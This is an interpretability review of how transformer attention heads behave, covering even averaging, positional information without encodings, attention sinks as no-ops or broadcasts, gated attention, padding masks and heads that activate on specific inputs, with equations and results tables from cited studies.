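An MLP can turn an average into something much less simple than a word count. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a one-layer transformer with constant, even attention to add two numbers modulo 59. The model learned to place the numbers around circles, with the number $a$ at angle $ka$. The average of two such points is

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

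On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their average lies near the centre, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock, the correct sum. The average of 6 and 7 lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 195 degrees, and doubling that also gives 30 degrees after a full turn. The attention head does the averaging and the MLP does the doubling. (*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by trying every input, and sets out to explain how the MLP does it.)

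The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The average of 1 and 7 falls at the centre, and so does the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The trained model reduces this problem by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent with only one circle intact and 91.4 percent with three.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that models with ordinary, trainable attention learn a different algorithm, which multiplies the two embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute this. They examined one trained model of each type released by Zhong and colleagues. In both models, a group of first-layer neurons effectively received the sum of the two embeddings, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in each group. If they are right, models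 that are free to attend selectively compute much the same sum as models that can't. Addition is a favourable case for averaging, however, because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter.

### How an even average encodes position

A head that averages its context evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, so the average depends on how many tokens it covers. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses this to prove that a causal model can recover absolute positions without position encoding.

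The proof constructs a suitable head. Every token's vector has a 1 in its first entry, and only BOS has a 1 in its second. The key matrix reads the first entry, so all keys are identical and every weight at position $t$ is $1/t$. The value matrix reads the second entry, so BOS has a value of 1 and all other tokens have a value of 0. The head therefore outputs exactly $1/t$, which an MLP can convert into $t$. Later layers can then use $t$ to attend by relative distance.

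The signal becomes faint in long texts because the outputs at positions $t$ and $t+1$ differ by $1/(t(t+1))$, which is about 0.009 at position 10 and about one millionth at position 1,000.

Trained models do learn positions without being given them. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, compared causal models of 1.3 billion parameters with masked models, which attend in both directions. The table gives their perplexities (lower is better), which are comparable only within a column:

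| Position encoding | Causal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Without position encoding, the causal model was almost as good as one with learned position vectors, while the masked language model failed. This fits the $1/t$ mechanism, because without a causal mask every token attends to the whole text, and the first token gets the same share of attention at every position.

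Haviv and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read a token's position from its vector. In the causal model without position encoding, the classifiers did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layers they did about as well as in a model with learned position vectors. The classifiers were more accurate near the start of a text, as expected from the shrinking differences. The model also used this information, since shuffling the preceding tokens raised its loss from about 4 to about 11. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model infers how many tokens precede each position, but they did not identify heads that do this.

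Averaging can reveal position even without a special first token. If the values point in unrelated directions, their average gets shorter as the text gets longer. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, calculate this for an untrained model with random input vectors. With starting weights of standard deviation $\sigma$ and vectors of width $d$, attention is nearly even, and each entry of the attention layer's output at position $m$ has a variance of

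$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

With their settings ($d=768$ and $\sigma=0.02$), this is $0.094/m$, while each entry of the token's own vector has variance 0.0004. The average is therefore much larger than the token's own vector at the start of a text, and the two are about the same size at position 236. Normalisation sets the length of their sum but preserves their relative sizes, so later layers can still recover the position.

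After Chi and colleagues trained such a model on text, its lowest layer still showed nearly even attention and a shrinking output, while the higher layers deviated from both patterns. They averaged the attention over all heads in a layer and 500 samples, which could hide selective heads.

A third clue is that neighbouring averages are similar because they share most of their terms. For unrelated values, the averages at positions $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{i/j}$. This is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 but 0.5 for positions 100 and 400. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information to the similarity of nearby embeddings. Spreading attention evenly is one way to produce that similarity.

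Broad heads can also pass on information about positions in models with position vectors. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that GPT-2's head 1.10 attends widely across the context and writes mostly positional information. For a given current token, at least 90 percent of the variation in the head's output lies in the directions GPT-2 uses for positions.

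### What repeated averaging costs

The main drawback of averaging is that it pushes a model towards rank collapse, where all tokens have the same vector. Each token's vector is a sum $x_i=\bar x+u_i$, where $\bar x$ is the mean over the text and $u_i$ is what distinguishes the token. Without a causal mask, an even average keeps $\bar x$ and deletes every $u_i$. This is an extreme low-pass filter, which in signal processing keeps the constant part of a signal and removes everything that varies. If a layer passed on only this average, the collapse would be complete after one step.

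Residual connections prevent this because the head adds its output to the existing vector:

$$x_i' = x_i + W_{OV}\,\bar x, \qquad x_i'-x_j' = x_i - x_j$$

The differences between token vectors don't change, but the part the vectors share can grow. Suppose the shared part initially accounts for 10 percent of each vector's squared length, and the OV matrix is the identity. Each layer then doubles the shared part, and the correlation between tokens rises from 0.10 to 0.31, 0.64, 0.88 and 0.97 over four layers. Once the next layer normalises the vectors, the differences are small compared with the shared part.

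This example is extreme because every layer adds the same vector again. If each OV matrix instead rotates the average to an unrelated direction and scales its length by $\alpha$, the squared length of the shared part grows by a factor of only $1+\alpha^2$ per layer. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt L$ in a model of $L$ layers, the squared length grows by a factor of less than $e\approx2.72$ in total, and the correlation rises from 0.10 to no more than 0.23. Noci and colleagues found that this $1/\sqrt L$ scaling is necessary to avoid collapse.

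Other features of trained models also help keep tokens distinct. A head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so an average needn't disturb the information in the rest. Other heads in the layer can attend selectively, and the MLPs process each token separately and can enlarge the differences between tokens. With a causal mask, the average also varies along the text, though slowly.

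Some smoothing may even help. The Context Broadcasting module described earlier halves the differences between tokens, yet it slightly improved an image model's accuracy.

### Replacing attention with its average

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues replaced attention maps with constants to find out how much trained models depend on attention that changes with the input. Their method, PAPA, averages each head's attention map entry by entry over a collection of texts, then uses that average for every input. The head's values still come from the current text, so information still moves between tokens, but the attention weights between positions are the same for every text.

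They applied this to base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which were released between 2018 and 2020. They left the models' weights unchanged and trained a classifier on top for each of six language tasks. Replacing every head's map reduced scores by 8 percent on average and by at most 20 percent. Replacing half the heads' maps usually made little difference. The models that did best with normal attention lost the most, which suggests that their advantage comes partly from using attention better.

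The 8 percent figure makes attention look less important than it is, because the classifiers can do a lot without any attention. For comparison, Hassid and colleagues also set all attention weights in RoBERTa-base to zero:

| Task | Normal attention | Average maps | Zero attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Detecting paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
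| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The average maps kept about nine tenths of what attention adds for finding names, but only about a quarter for inference between sentences. These fixed maps seem to be adequate when the useful words are usually nearby, but much less so when the model has to compare particular words in two sentences.

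Performance also fell more on predicting masked words, the task these models were trained on, than on the six tasks. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models are specialised for that task rather than because it needs more attention. ELECTRA, which was trained differently, had a smaller drop, but it also started from a much worse score.

Most of the average maps in PAPA were far from even. About 90 percent had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 percent put most of their weight on the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP]. A head that always attends to the previous word, for example, has constant attention but doesn't spread it. Hassid and colleagues didn't include uniform maps among their alternatives, so their results show that many heads have a useful default pattern, but not that an even pattern would suffice.

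The 2026 study by Adler and colleagues uses a different kind of average, based on which tokens are present and not where they are. For each head, they measured $A_{st}$, the average attention that token $s$ gives to token $t$ in texts where $t$ is available, and $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head writes when it attends to $t$. In a context $X$ with no repeated tokens, the replacement for the head's output is

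$$\hat z = \sum_{t\in X}\frac{A_{st}}{\sum_{t'\in X}A_{st'}}\;\mu_t$$

The order of the words doesn't affect this output. Adler and colleagues substituted it for every head's output in Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training. They made the substitution wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which is about 65 percent of positions.

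For roughly the first 100 training steps, the substitution changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, even though the models' loss fell by more than three nats in that time. The substitution began to raise the loss after about step 128, and its effect grew rapidly through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. After 100 billion tokens of training, it raised the loss by between 2.5 and 2.8 nats in the two larger models. This sequence resembles the one in Edelman and colleagues' small models, which also learned counting before induction.

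In this early period, a head's attention averaged over the corpus is close to uniform. At the start of training, each head's average attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between tokens, as random weights would produce. The attention patterns hardly changed while the values, MLPs and embeddings learned, which supports the two-stage account of Li and colleagues. A model can therefore learn a great deal from nearly even attention, but these heads were even because training hadn't yet changed them. By the end of training, the typical variation was more than a factor of 20.

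For finished models, Adler and colleagues tested how well different fixed attention patterns predict the average vector of each token as it passes through the layers. The table shows the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors, where 1 is perfect:

| Attention pattern | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus average | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Based on which words occur near each other | 0.834 | 0.724 |
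| No context | 0.797 | 0.686 |
| Even over the 1,000 common tokens | 0.776 | 0.666 |

The even pattern did worse than ignoring the context. However, it gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, whereas a diffuse head gives every position the same weight, so a word that occurs ten times gets ten times the attention of a word that occurs once. The comparison therefore shows that preferences between tokens matter in these models, but it doesn't directly test uniform attention over a text.

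A head can also match its corpus average closely and still be highly selective. GPT-2's duplicate-token heads are among the most predictable in the model because they have a fixed preference for attending to copies of the current token. Predictable heads can be important, too. Four of the six most predictable heads in GPT-2 were among the eight that contributed most to the predictions in the table, and all four are in the first layer.

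Some heads in the Pythia models started with nearly even attention and barely changed throughout training, which makes them good candidates for heads that average by default. But Adler and colleagues averaged attention over many texts before measuring how even it was, and this can make a selective head, such as an induction head, look diffuse.

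## Is a head that attends only to the first token or to padding switched off?

The idea that such heads are switched off comes from research on BERT (2018). Clark and colleagues measured where BERT's heads attend and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], the token that separates and ends passages. [SEP] usually occurs twice in an input of 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give it only about 1/64 of the weight.

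Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function does not apply. For example, the head that links direct objects to their verbs attends mostly to [SEP] from words that aren't nouns. They proposed this because their results didn't fit another possible explanation, that [SEP] collects information about its passage for other tokens to read. If it did, heads should attend broadly from [SEP], but more than 90 percent of the attention from [SEP] went to [SEP] tokens.

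They also calculated how fast BERT's loss changes as the attention weight on a token changes. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, this gradient is very small for [SEP]. In the notation used earlier, with $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i^\top W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The gradient is small if the head writes almost nothing when it attends to the token, but also if the loss hardly depends on what the head writes, or if the two vectors are at right angles. The result is therefore consistent with the no-op reading but does not establish it.

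### Weight and value

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and measured the length of each transformed vector, $W_{OV}x_j$ plus any bias. The rank correlation between this length and the attention weight was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The special tokens had large weights but short vectors, so their contributions, which are the product of the two, were small.

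Common words in general, not just sinks, had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, while attention weights hardly depended on frequency. [SEP], the comma and the full stop are all among BERT's 30 most common tokens.

Both facts are necessary for a no-op. A head with all its weight on a sink can still write a large vector if the sink's value is not near zero, as in the four-token example in the first section.

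A small value vector at the sink does not switch a head off if the sink receives only part of the attention weight. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found a BERT head that, on some inputs, put nearly all its weight on delimiters with small values and wrote almost nothing. On other inputs, the same head also gave some weight to ordinary tokens and made partial updates at their positions.

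The bound from Fesser and colleagues quoted in the first section makes the link between weight and value exact. Their proof splits the output into the sink's part and a remainder $r_i$ from all other tokens, which have at most $\epsilon$ of the weight between them:

$$o_i = a_{is}v_s + r_i, \qquad \lVert r_i\rVert \le \epsilon V_{\max}$$

If the output is no longer than $\delta$, then $(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert \le \delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$, which is the bound. Conversely, the same split shows that the output can't be longer than $\lVert v_s\rVert + \epsilon V_{\max}$. For a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token, a near-zero value vector at that token is therefore necessary and sufficient for a no-op.

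A token can have a near-zero value even in a model that rescales every input vector to the same length. Sun and colleagues describe a process in Llama and Qwen models that helps to explain how. An early MLP, in Llama 2-7B as early as the second layer, adds very large numbers to a few entries of the sink token's vector. After rescaling, those entries dominate, so the heads in most later layers receive almost the same vector for that token. A head's value matrix then only has to map this one direction to nearly zero, while its key matrix can give the same direction a high score.

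### Two tasks with the same stripe

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. Both tasks produce the vertical stripe of a sink in the attention map, but they require opposite outputs.

In the no-op task, a fixed direction divides 32 random input vectors into two groups. A single head has to reproduce the vectors in one group and write zero for the other, so a head that is always off can't solve the task. In every run, training produced a sink with a near-zero value rather than a solution in which the values of many tokens cancelled out.

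For causal tests, they trained a related model with one token set aside as a possible sink. Positions that needed no update gave this token 99.3 percent of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2 percent. After the output matrix, its value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. They then changed either the value or the attention:

| Change | Task error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
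| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Move the sink's attention to other tokens | 0.144 |

The error was large when the sink had an ordinary value vector, which confirms that the head's attention to the sink could carry a substantial vector. The head wrote almost nothing only because the sink's own value vector was close to zero. Moving the attention to other positions also did harm, so the model depended on the sink even though the sink contributed almost nothing to the head's output.

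In the broadcast task, a two-layer model has to add a rotated copy of one input vector to every position. The vector to copy is the one that extends furthest along a fixed direction, so its position varies from input to input. The trained model again had a stripe at the chosen token, but that token's value vector had the same length as those of other tokens, about 5.5.

The head's outputs at all positions were also multiples of nearly the same vector. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank of the matrix $U$, which has one output per row:

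$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}$$

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is 1 when every row is a multiple of one vector. They identify a broadcast by an ordinary value together with a stable rank near 1, and a no-op by a negligible value. Stable rank alone can't identify a broadcast because it doesn't depend on the size of the output.

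To test whether a sink carried the content, they replaced its value with the corresponding value from a different input. In a model with sinks in both layers, doing this in the second layer made the output match the other input's answer, and the error against that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The same swap in the first layer reduced that error only to 1.87. But setting the first-layer sink's value to zero raised the task error from 0.05 to 4.37. The model therefore needed the first-layer sink, which also met the attention and value criteria for a broadcast, even though it did not directly carry the content the model had to copy.

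### Sinks in trained image models

Fesser and colleagues then measured every sink they found in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 image model. The sinks formed two clusters. In one, mostly in the early and middle layers, the sinks' value vectors were less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. In the other, mostly in deeper layers, the value vectors had ordinary lengths and the outputs had a stable rank of about 1. An OpenAI CLIP model also contained both kinds.

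Another version of DINOv2-G has registers, which are extra learned tokens that represent no part of the image. Most of the sinks moved to the registers, and they were of the same two kinds as before. Most had very short value vectors, and a smaller group looked like broadcasts.

The researchers also changed the sinks' values in trained image models and measured how much the final vectors of the image patches changed:

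| Change | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

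The no-op-like sinks behaved like the one in the artificial task. The model also depends on the vector that broadcast-like sinks write, but, more surprisingly, a vector from a different image works almost as well. In the heads tested, broadcast-like sinks therefore act mainly as biases, like a BOS token with an ordinary value in a causal language model.

Removing a head's attention to a no-op-like sink does harm because the head then starts writing a mixture of ordinary values, as happened in Oskin's experiment on Mistral-7B. Such a head is switched off in the sense that it writes nothing, but it stays off only because it attends to the sink.

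### Giving heads another way to write nothing

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to output nothing, a model with another way should have fewer sinks. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two such alternatives to remove extreme activations, which make models hard to compress to 8-bit numbers. In BERT, more than 97 percent of these outliers occurred at delimiters. The researchers argued that softmax weights can approach zero only if the scores are very far apart, so training keeps enlarging the activations that separate the scores.

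Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls below zero:

$$\tilde a_j = \max\big(0,\ (1-\gamma)\,a_j+\gamma\big), \qquad \gamma<0$$

With $\gamma=-0.03$, every weight below 2.9 percent becomes exactly zero, and the weights no longer have to sum to one. Over 128 tokens, a uniform head gives each token 0.8 percent, so all its weights become zero and it outputs nothing. A head in such a model can therefore switch off by attending evenly, without a sink.

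Clipping reduced BERT's largest activation from 735 to 20. With a version that allowed weights of exactly one but not exactly zero, it was 741, so the reduction depended on allowing exact zeros. The other method, a form of gated attention, reduced it to 39. Neither method made BERT's predictions worse. In a small OPT language model, clipping made predictions slightly worse and gating made them slightly better. These experiments support the no-op reading only indirectly, because they measured activations and not the share of attention on sinks.

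*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* measured that share directly. The researchers trained models of 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens with different kinds of gate:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each entry of each head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number for each head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
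| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The sink almost disappears only when the model can switch off individual heads at individual positions. A gate shared across heads can't switch off one head and leave the others on. A gate on the values depends on the token being attended to, so it can't switch off a head at one position and leave it on at the next. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't switch off any head, and the first token keeps nearly all its attention.

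This pattern is strong evidence that sinks in language models mostly serve as no-ops. A gate can shrink what a head writes, but it can't supply a fixed vector. If heads had mainly used the first token to write a bias, gates alone would not have made attending to it unnecessary. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model trained with gates might learn to produce its biases elsewhere, such as in the MLPs.

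The table also shows that a large sink doesn't require extreme activations, since gating the values removed most of them but left 30 percent of the attention on the first token. Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion by changing the normalisation. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 improved perplexity while leaving the sink in place, so removing sinks can't fully explain why gated models predict better.

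### Gating in an image model

Gates had a different effect in the image models that Fesser and colleagues trained. They counted a head as having a sink on an image if at least 90 percent of positions gave at least half their attention to the same token. They called a sink no-op-like if the length of its value was at most 0.2 times the average for the other values, and broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times that average.

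Gating reduced no-op-like sinks from 0.25 to 0 per image, but raised broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80, or about 1 percent of the heads counted. The fall depends on the counting rule, because the ungated model has at most 0.02 no-op-like sinks per image if every position must give the sink at least half its attention. The rise also appears under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 broadcast-like sinks per image. Each figure comes from a single training run.

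Fesser and colleagues conclude that once heads can suppress their output directly, the model uses sinks for shared updates instead. To test this, they added a separate pathway that pools all tokens into one vector and sends it back to every position, and they penalized attention outputs that are the same at every position. Combined with gating, these changes reduced broadcast-like sinks to 0.53 per image.

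Another possible explanation for the increase is that the count uses attention weights and value lengths but leaves out the gate, which multiplies the output after both. A gated head can attend to a token with an ordinary value and still be a no-op, because closing its gate makes it write nothing. It would still be counted as a broadcast. Measuring the outputs after the gate would show how many of the 3.80 sinks write a shared vector.

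### The sink as a gate

Even without an explicit gate, a sink can do the work of one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows this by separating the sink from the other tokens. If the sink's value is zero, the output is

$$o = (1-a_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}}\tilde a_j v_j, \qquad 1-a_{\text{sink}} = \sigma\Big(\log\!\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}}e^{s_j}-s_{\text{sink}}\Big)$$

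where $\tilde a_j$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The head computes an ordinary average of the other tokens and multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1.

The three designs open and close this gate in different ways. A learned number in the softmax, as in GPT-OSS, is the same for every token, so the gate closes when nothing in the context matches the query well. The score of a real first token also depends on the query, so the current token can close the gate even when there are good matches. An explicit gate depends only on the current token, not on the matches.

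The equation holds only if the sink's value is close to zero. To check this, the researchers set the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models, either in all heads or only in those that gave it more than 75 percent of their attention on average:

| Model and test | Unchanged | Zero in strong sink heads | Zero in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.4 | 75.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine tests | 70.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 |
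| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.1 | 79.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine tests | 66.9 | 67.1 | 65.9 |

The strong sink heads pass the test, since their first-token value contributes nothing these benchmarks detect. The paper also calls the drop in scores for all heads negligible, but Qwen3-8B lost 25 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some heads with weaker sinks must therefore write something useful when they attend to the first token, perhaps a fixed vector or information about the first word.

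The paper scores the importance of every head as $1-a_{\text{sink}}$. If a head puts 60 percent of its weight on a first token whose value vector has an ordinary length, its score would be 0.4 even though most of its output comes from that token. The paper suggests identifying sinks by both high attention and a short value vector, which would avoid this mistake.

DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned number in its softmax, but according to the paper, the first token can still receive substantial attention, as in GPT-OSS. This is possibly for the reason suggested earlier, that some heads must attend to a token with a value in order to write a fixed vector.

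### Padding and masks

Unlike the first token, a padding token normally receives no attention, because software sets its scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weights exactly zero. If an attention map of a language model shows weight on padding, the cause is most likely in the software.

The padding mask may be missing, and how much this matters depends on the head. If an input has 20 real tokens and 80 padding tokens, a head that attends evenly gives 80 percent of its weight to padding, while a head with 99 percent of its weight on BOS hardly changes. In a causal model, the position of the padding also matters. Padding at the end can't affect the real tokens, because they can't attend to later positions. Padding at the front can affect them, and it also occupies the first position, where a sink would normally form.

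Alternatively, the attention may come from the padding tokens. Masks usually stop real tokens from attending to padding, but the software still computes a row of weights for each padding position. Some masks allow attention only between positions with the same label, so padding tokens attend to one another. These rows don't affect the real tokens, so a survey of attention should leave them out.

The most misleading case is a row in which the mask blocks every key. This happens when padding comes first in a causal model, because the causal mask lets the first padding token attend only to itself and the padding mask blocks that too. With scores of minus infinity, the softmax would divide zero by zero, so programmers often use a large negative number $M$ instead. If the software replaces every score in the row with $M$, the scores are equal and the weights are exactly uniform. Some of that weight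 can fall on later tokens that the causal mask should have hidden.

If the software instead adds the same $M$ to every score, $M$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+M}}{\sum_l e^{s_l+M}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

The row then looks as if there were no mask, unless rounding erases the differences between scores. The most negative 32-bit floating-point number is about $-3.4\times10^{38}$, and adding a score of 5 to it leaves it unchanged, so the weights come out uniform. With $M=-10{,}000$, the differences are preserved to within about 0.001, so the head's pattern is nearly the same as without the mask.

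These uniform rows can make a selective head look diffuse. Suppose a 60-token text has 40 padding tokens in front, and the head's normalised entropy averages 0.30 over the rows for the real tokens. If the 40 padding rows are uniform, the average over all 100 rows is 0.58. The error is easy to recognise because the same rows are uniform in every head and layer.

### Image generators that use their padding

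Some models allow attention to padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined six image generators that pad the prompt to a fixed length. A text encoder converts the padded prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which can attend to the padding, uses them to produce the picture.

To find out whether the padding carried information, the researchers encoded 500 prompts and replaced part of each result with vectors from an input that contained only padding. In one condition they kept the vectors of the prompt's own tokens, and in the other they kept only the padding that the encoder had processed alongside the prompt. The table shows how far the resulting images were from normal ones, using a distance called KID (lower is closer):

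| Model | Text encoder | Prompt tokens only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The padding carried almost nothing about the prompt when developers used a frozen encoder, which is one trained for another purpose and left unchanged. Encoders that they trained together with the image generator did store information there. In LLaMA-UNet, padding alone gave more normal images than the prompt's own tokens did. The padding comes after the prompt, so even a causal encoder can collect information from the whole prompt at those positions. Most of the information was in the padding nearest the prompt. Images made from the first fifth of the padding scored 0.30 for how well they matched the text, compared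 with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

Padding that starts with no information about the prompt can also gain some later. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens attend to each other during image generation, so the padding vectors change. The researchers repeated their replacements in FLUX before every attention block at every step. When they left only the padding intact, the image had a similarity of 0.72 to the normal one, compared with 0.46 for an empty prompt and 0.91 when they left only the prompt tokens intact.

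The padding in FLUX seems to hold visual detail more than meaning. For a prompt about a raccoon asleep in a cosy living room, padding alone produced a cosy style but not the scene. A head in FLUX that attends to padding may therefore retrieve details that earlier layers stored there. Stable Diffusion XL, whose text vectors stay fixed while the image forms, produced consistent images even without padding.

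## Do quiet heads wait for rare triggers?

Some quiet heads do wait for a trigger, although the triggers that researchers have identified are mostly common ones. The best-known example is the Llama 2-7B head that Guo and colleagues found to be active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. They label it head 25 in layer 16, counting both from zero. (One sentence of their paper has head 26, apparently a misprint.)

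On Wikipedia text, the head attended mainly to the first token, while on code from GitHub it attended to various other tokens. When the researchers set the head's values to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia text. This is stronger evidence than the attention maps because it shows that the model relies on the head for code but not for Wikipedia text. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads also depend on the kind of text, and that they chose this one because its trigger was easy to describe.

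### A small model that learns to wait

To study how such heads arise, Guo and colleagues designed the Bigram-Backcopy task, which uses 64 characters. Normally, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger (a "t", an "e" or a space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger. For example, if the text ends in "he", the next character is "h".

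A one-layer model with a single head and an MLP learned to use them for different predictions. At triggers, the head attended to the previous character. Everywhere else it attended to BOS, whose value was very small. Removing the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guesses but didn't change the other predictions. The model could still copy without the MLP, but its other predictions were close to random.

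The three triggers are the most frequent characters in the source text, so a head can learn to write nothing between triggers even when they are common, as long as writing there would not help. Here, the MLP already predicts the next character well, and adding a copied character would make the prediction worse.

Both kinds of prediction were nearly optimal within 1,000 steps, but the sink kept growing long afterward, as the score for BOS rose and its value shrank. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. A small BOS value makes attending to BOS a better way for the head to output almost nothing, and more attention to BOS pushes its value to shrink further. In a simplified model with a small, fixed BOS value, they prove that the BOS score grows as $\tfrac12\log t$ with training time $t$, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15 to the score.

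They saw a similar sequence in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. The share of attention on the first token and on full stops rose above 90 percent early in training, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These measurements come from a single short prompt.

### Apostrophes and repeated text

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B has a simpler trigger. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that the head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In "I'm", only the "m" attends to the apostrophe. The fast-rotating entries of the head's queries and keys pick out the previous position, and the slow ones probably keep its attention on BOS the rest of the time.

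In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured the lengths of the head's value vectors on an example text. BOS had the shortest vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head writes little by default and much more after an apostrophe. The measurement doesn't show how much Gemma's predictions depend on the head.

Induction heads become active when text repeats. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, found that three of them in GPT-2 small (5.1, 7.2 and 8.1) put 79 to 97 percent of their attention on BOS in ordinary text. Li then gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Induction heads kept attending to BOS during the first pass, but during the second their attention to the matching positions reached 84 to 93 percent. Previous-token heads,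 which are always active, did not change.

Li repeated the test on Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B, measuring how strongly a head's attention matrix can amplify differences between tokens. Heads that were more induction-like tended to show a larger increase in this measure on repeated text. The correlation was 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia, but only 0.18 in Llama, the largest of the three models.

When these heads are active, they also affect later layers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that forcing head 5.1 in GPT-2 to attend only to BOS significantly reduced the average activation of a last-layer neuron that adjusts how confident the model's predictions are.

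However, most heads are not simply on or off. Oskin counted how often each head in Mistral-7B put at least 90 percent of its attention on sinks while the model read novels. The median head did so at only 3.8 percent of positions, and a quarter of heads at more than 22.6 percent. Yet sinks received 60 percent of all attention, so heads attend partly to sinks much more often than they go completely dormant.

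### Why even attention is a poor off state

A head with a tiny query attends evenly and writes the average of the values. To see how small this average can be, write each value as $\mu+u_j$, where $\mu$ is the part that all values in the text share. If the remaining parts are unrelated and have a typical length of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ values has an expected squared length of

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\bar v\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

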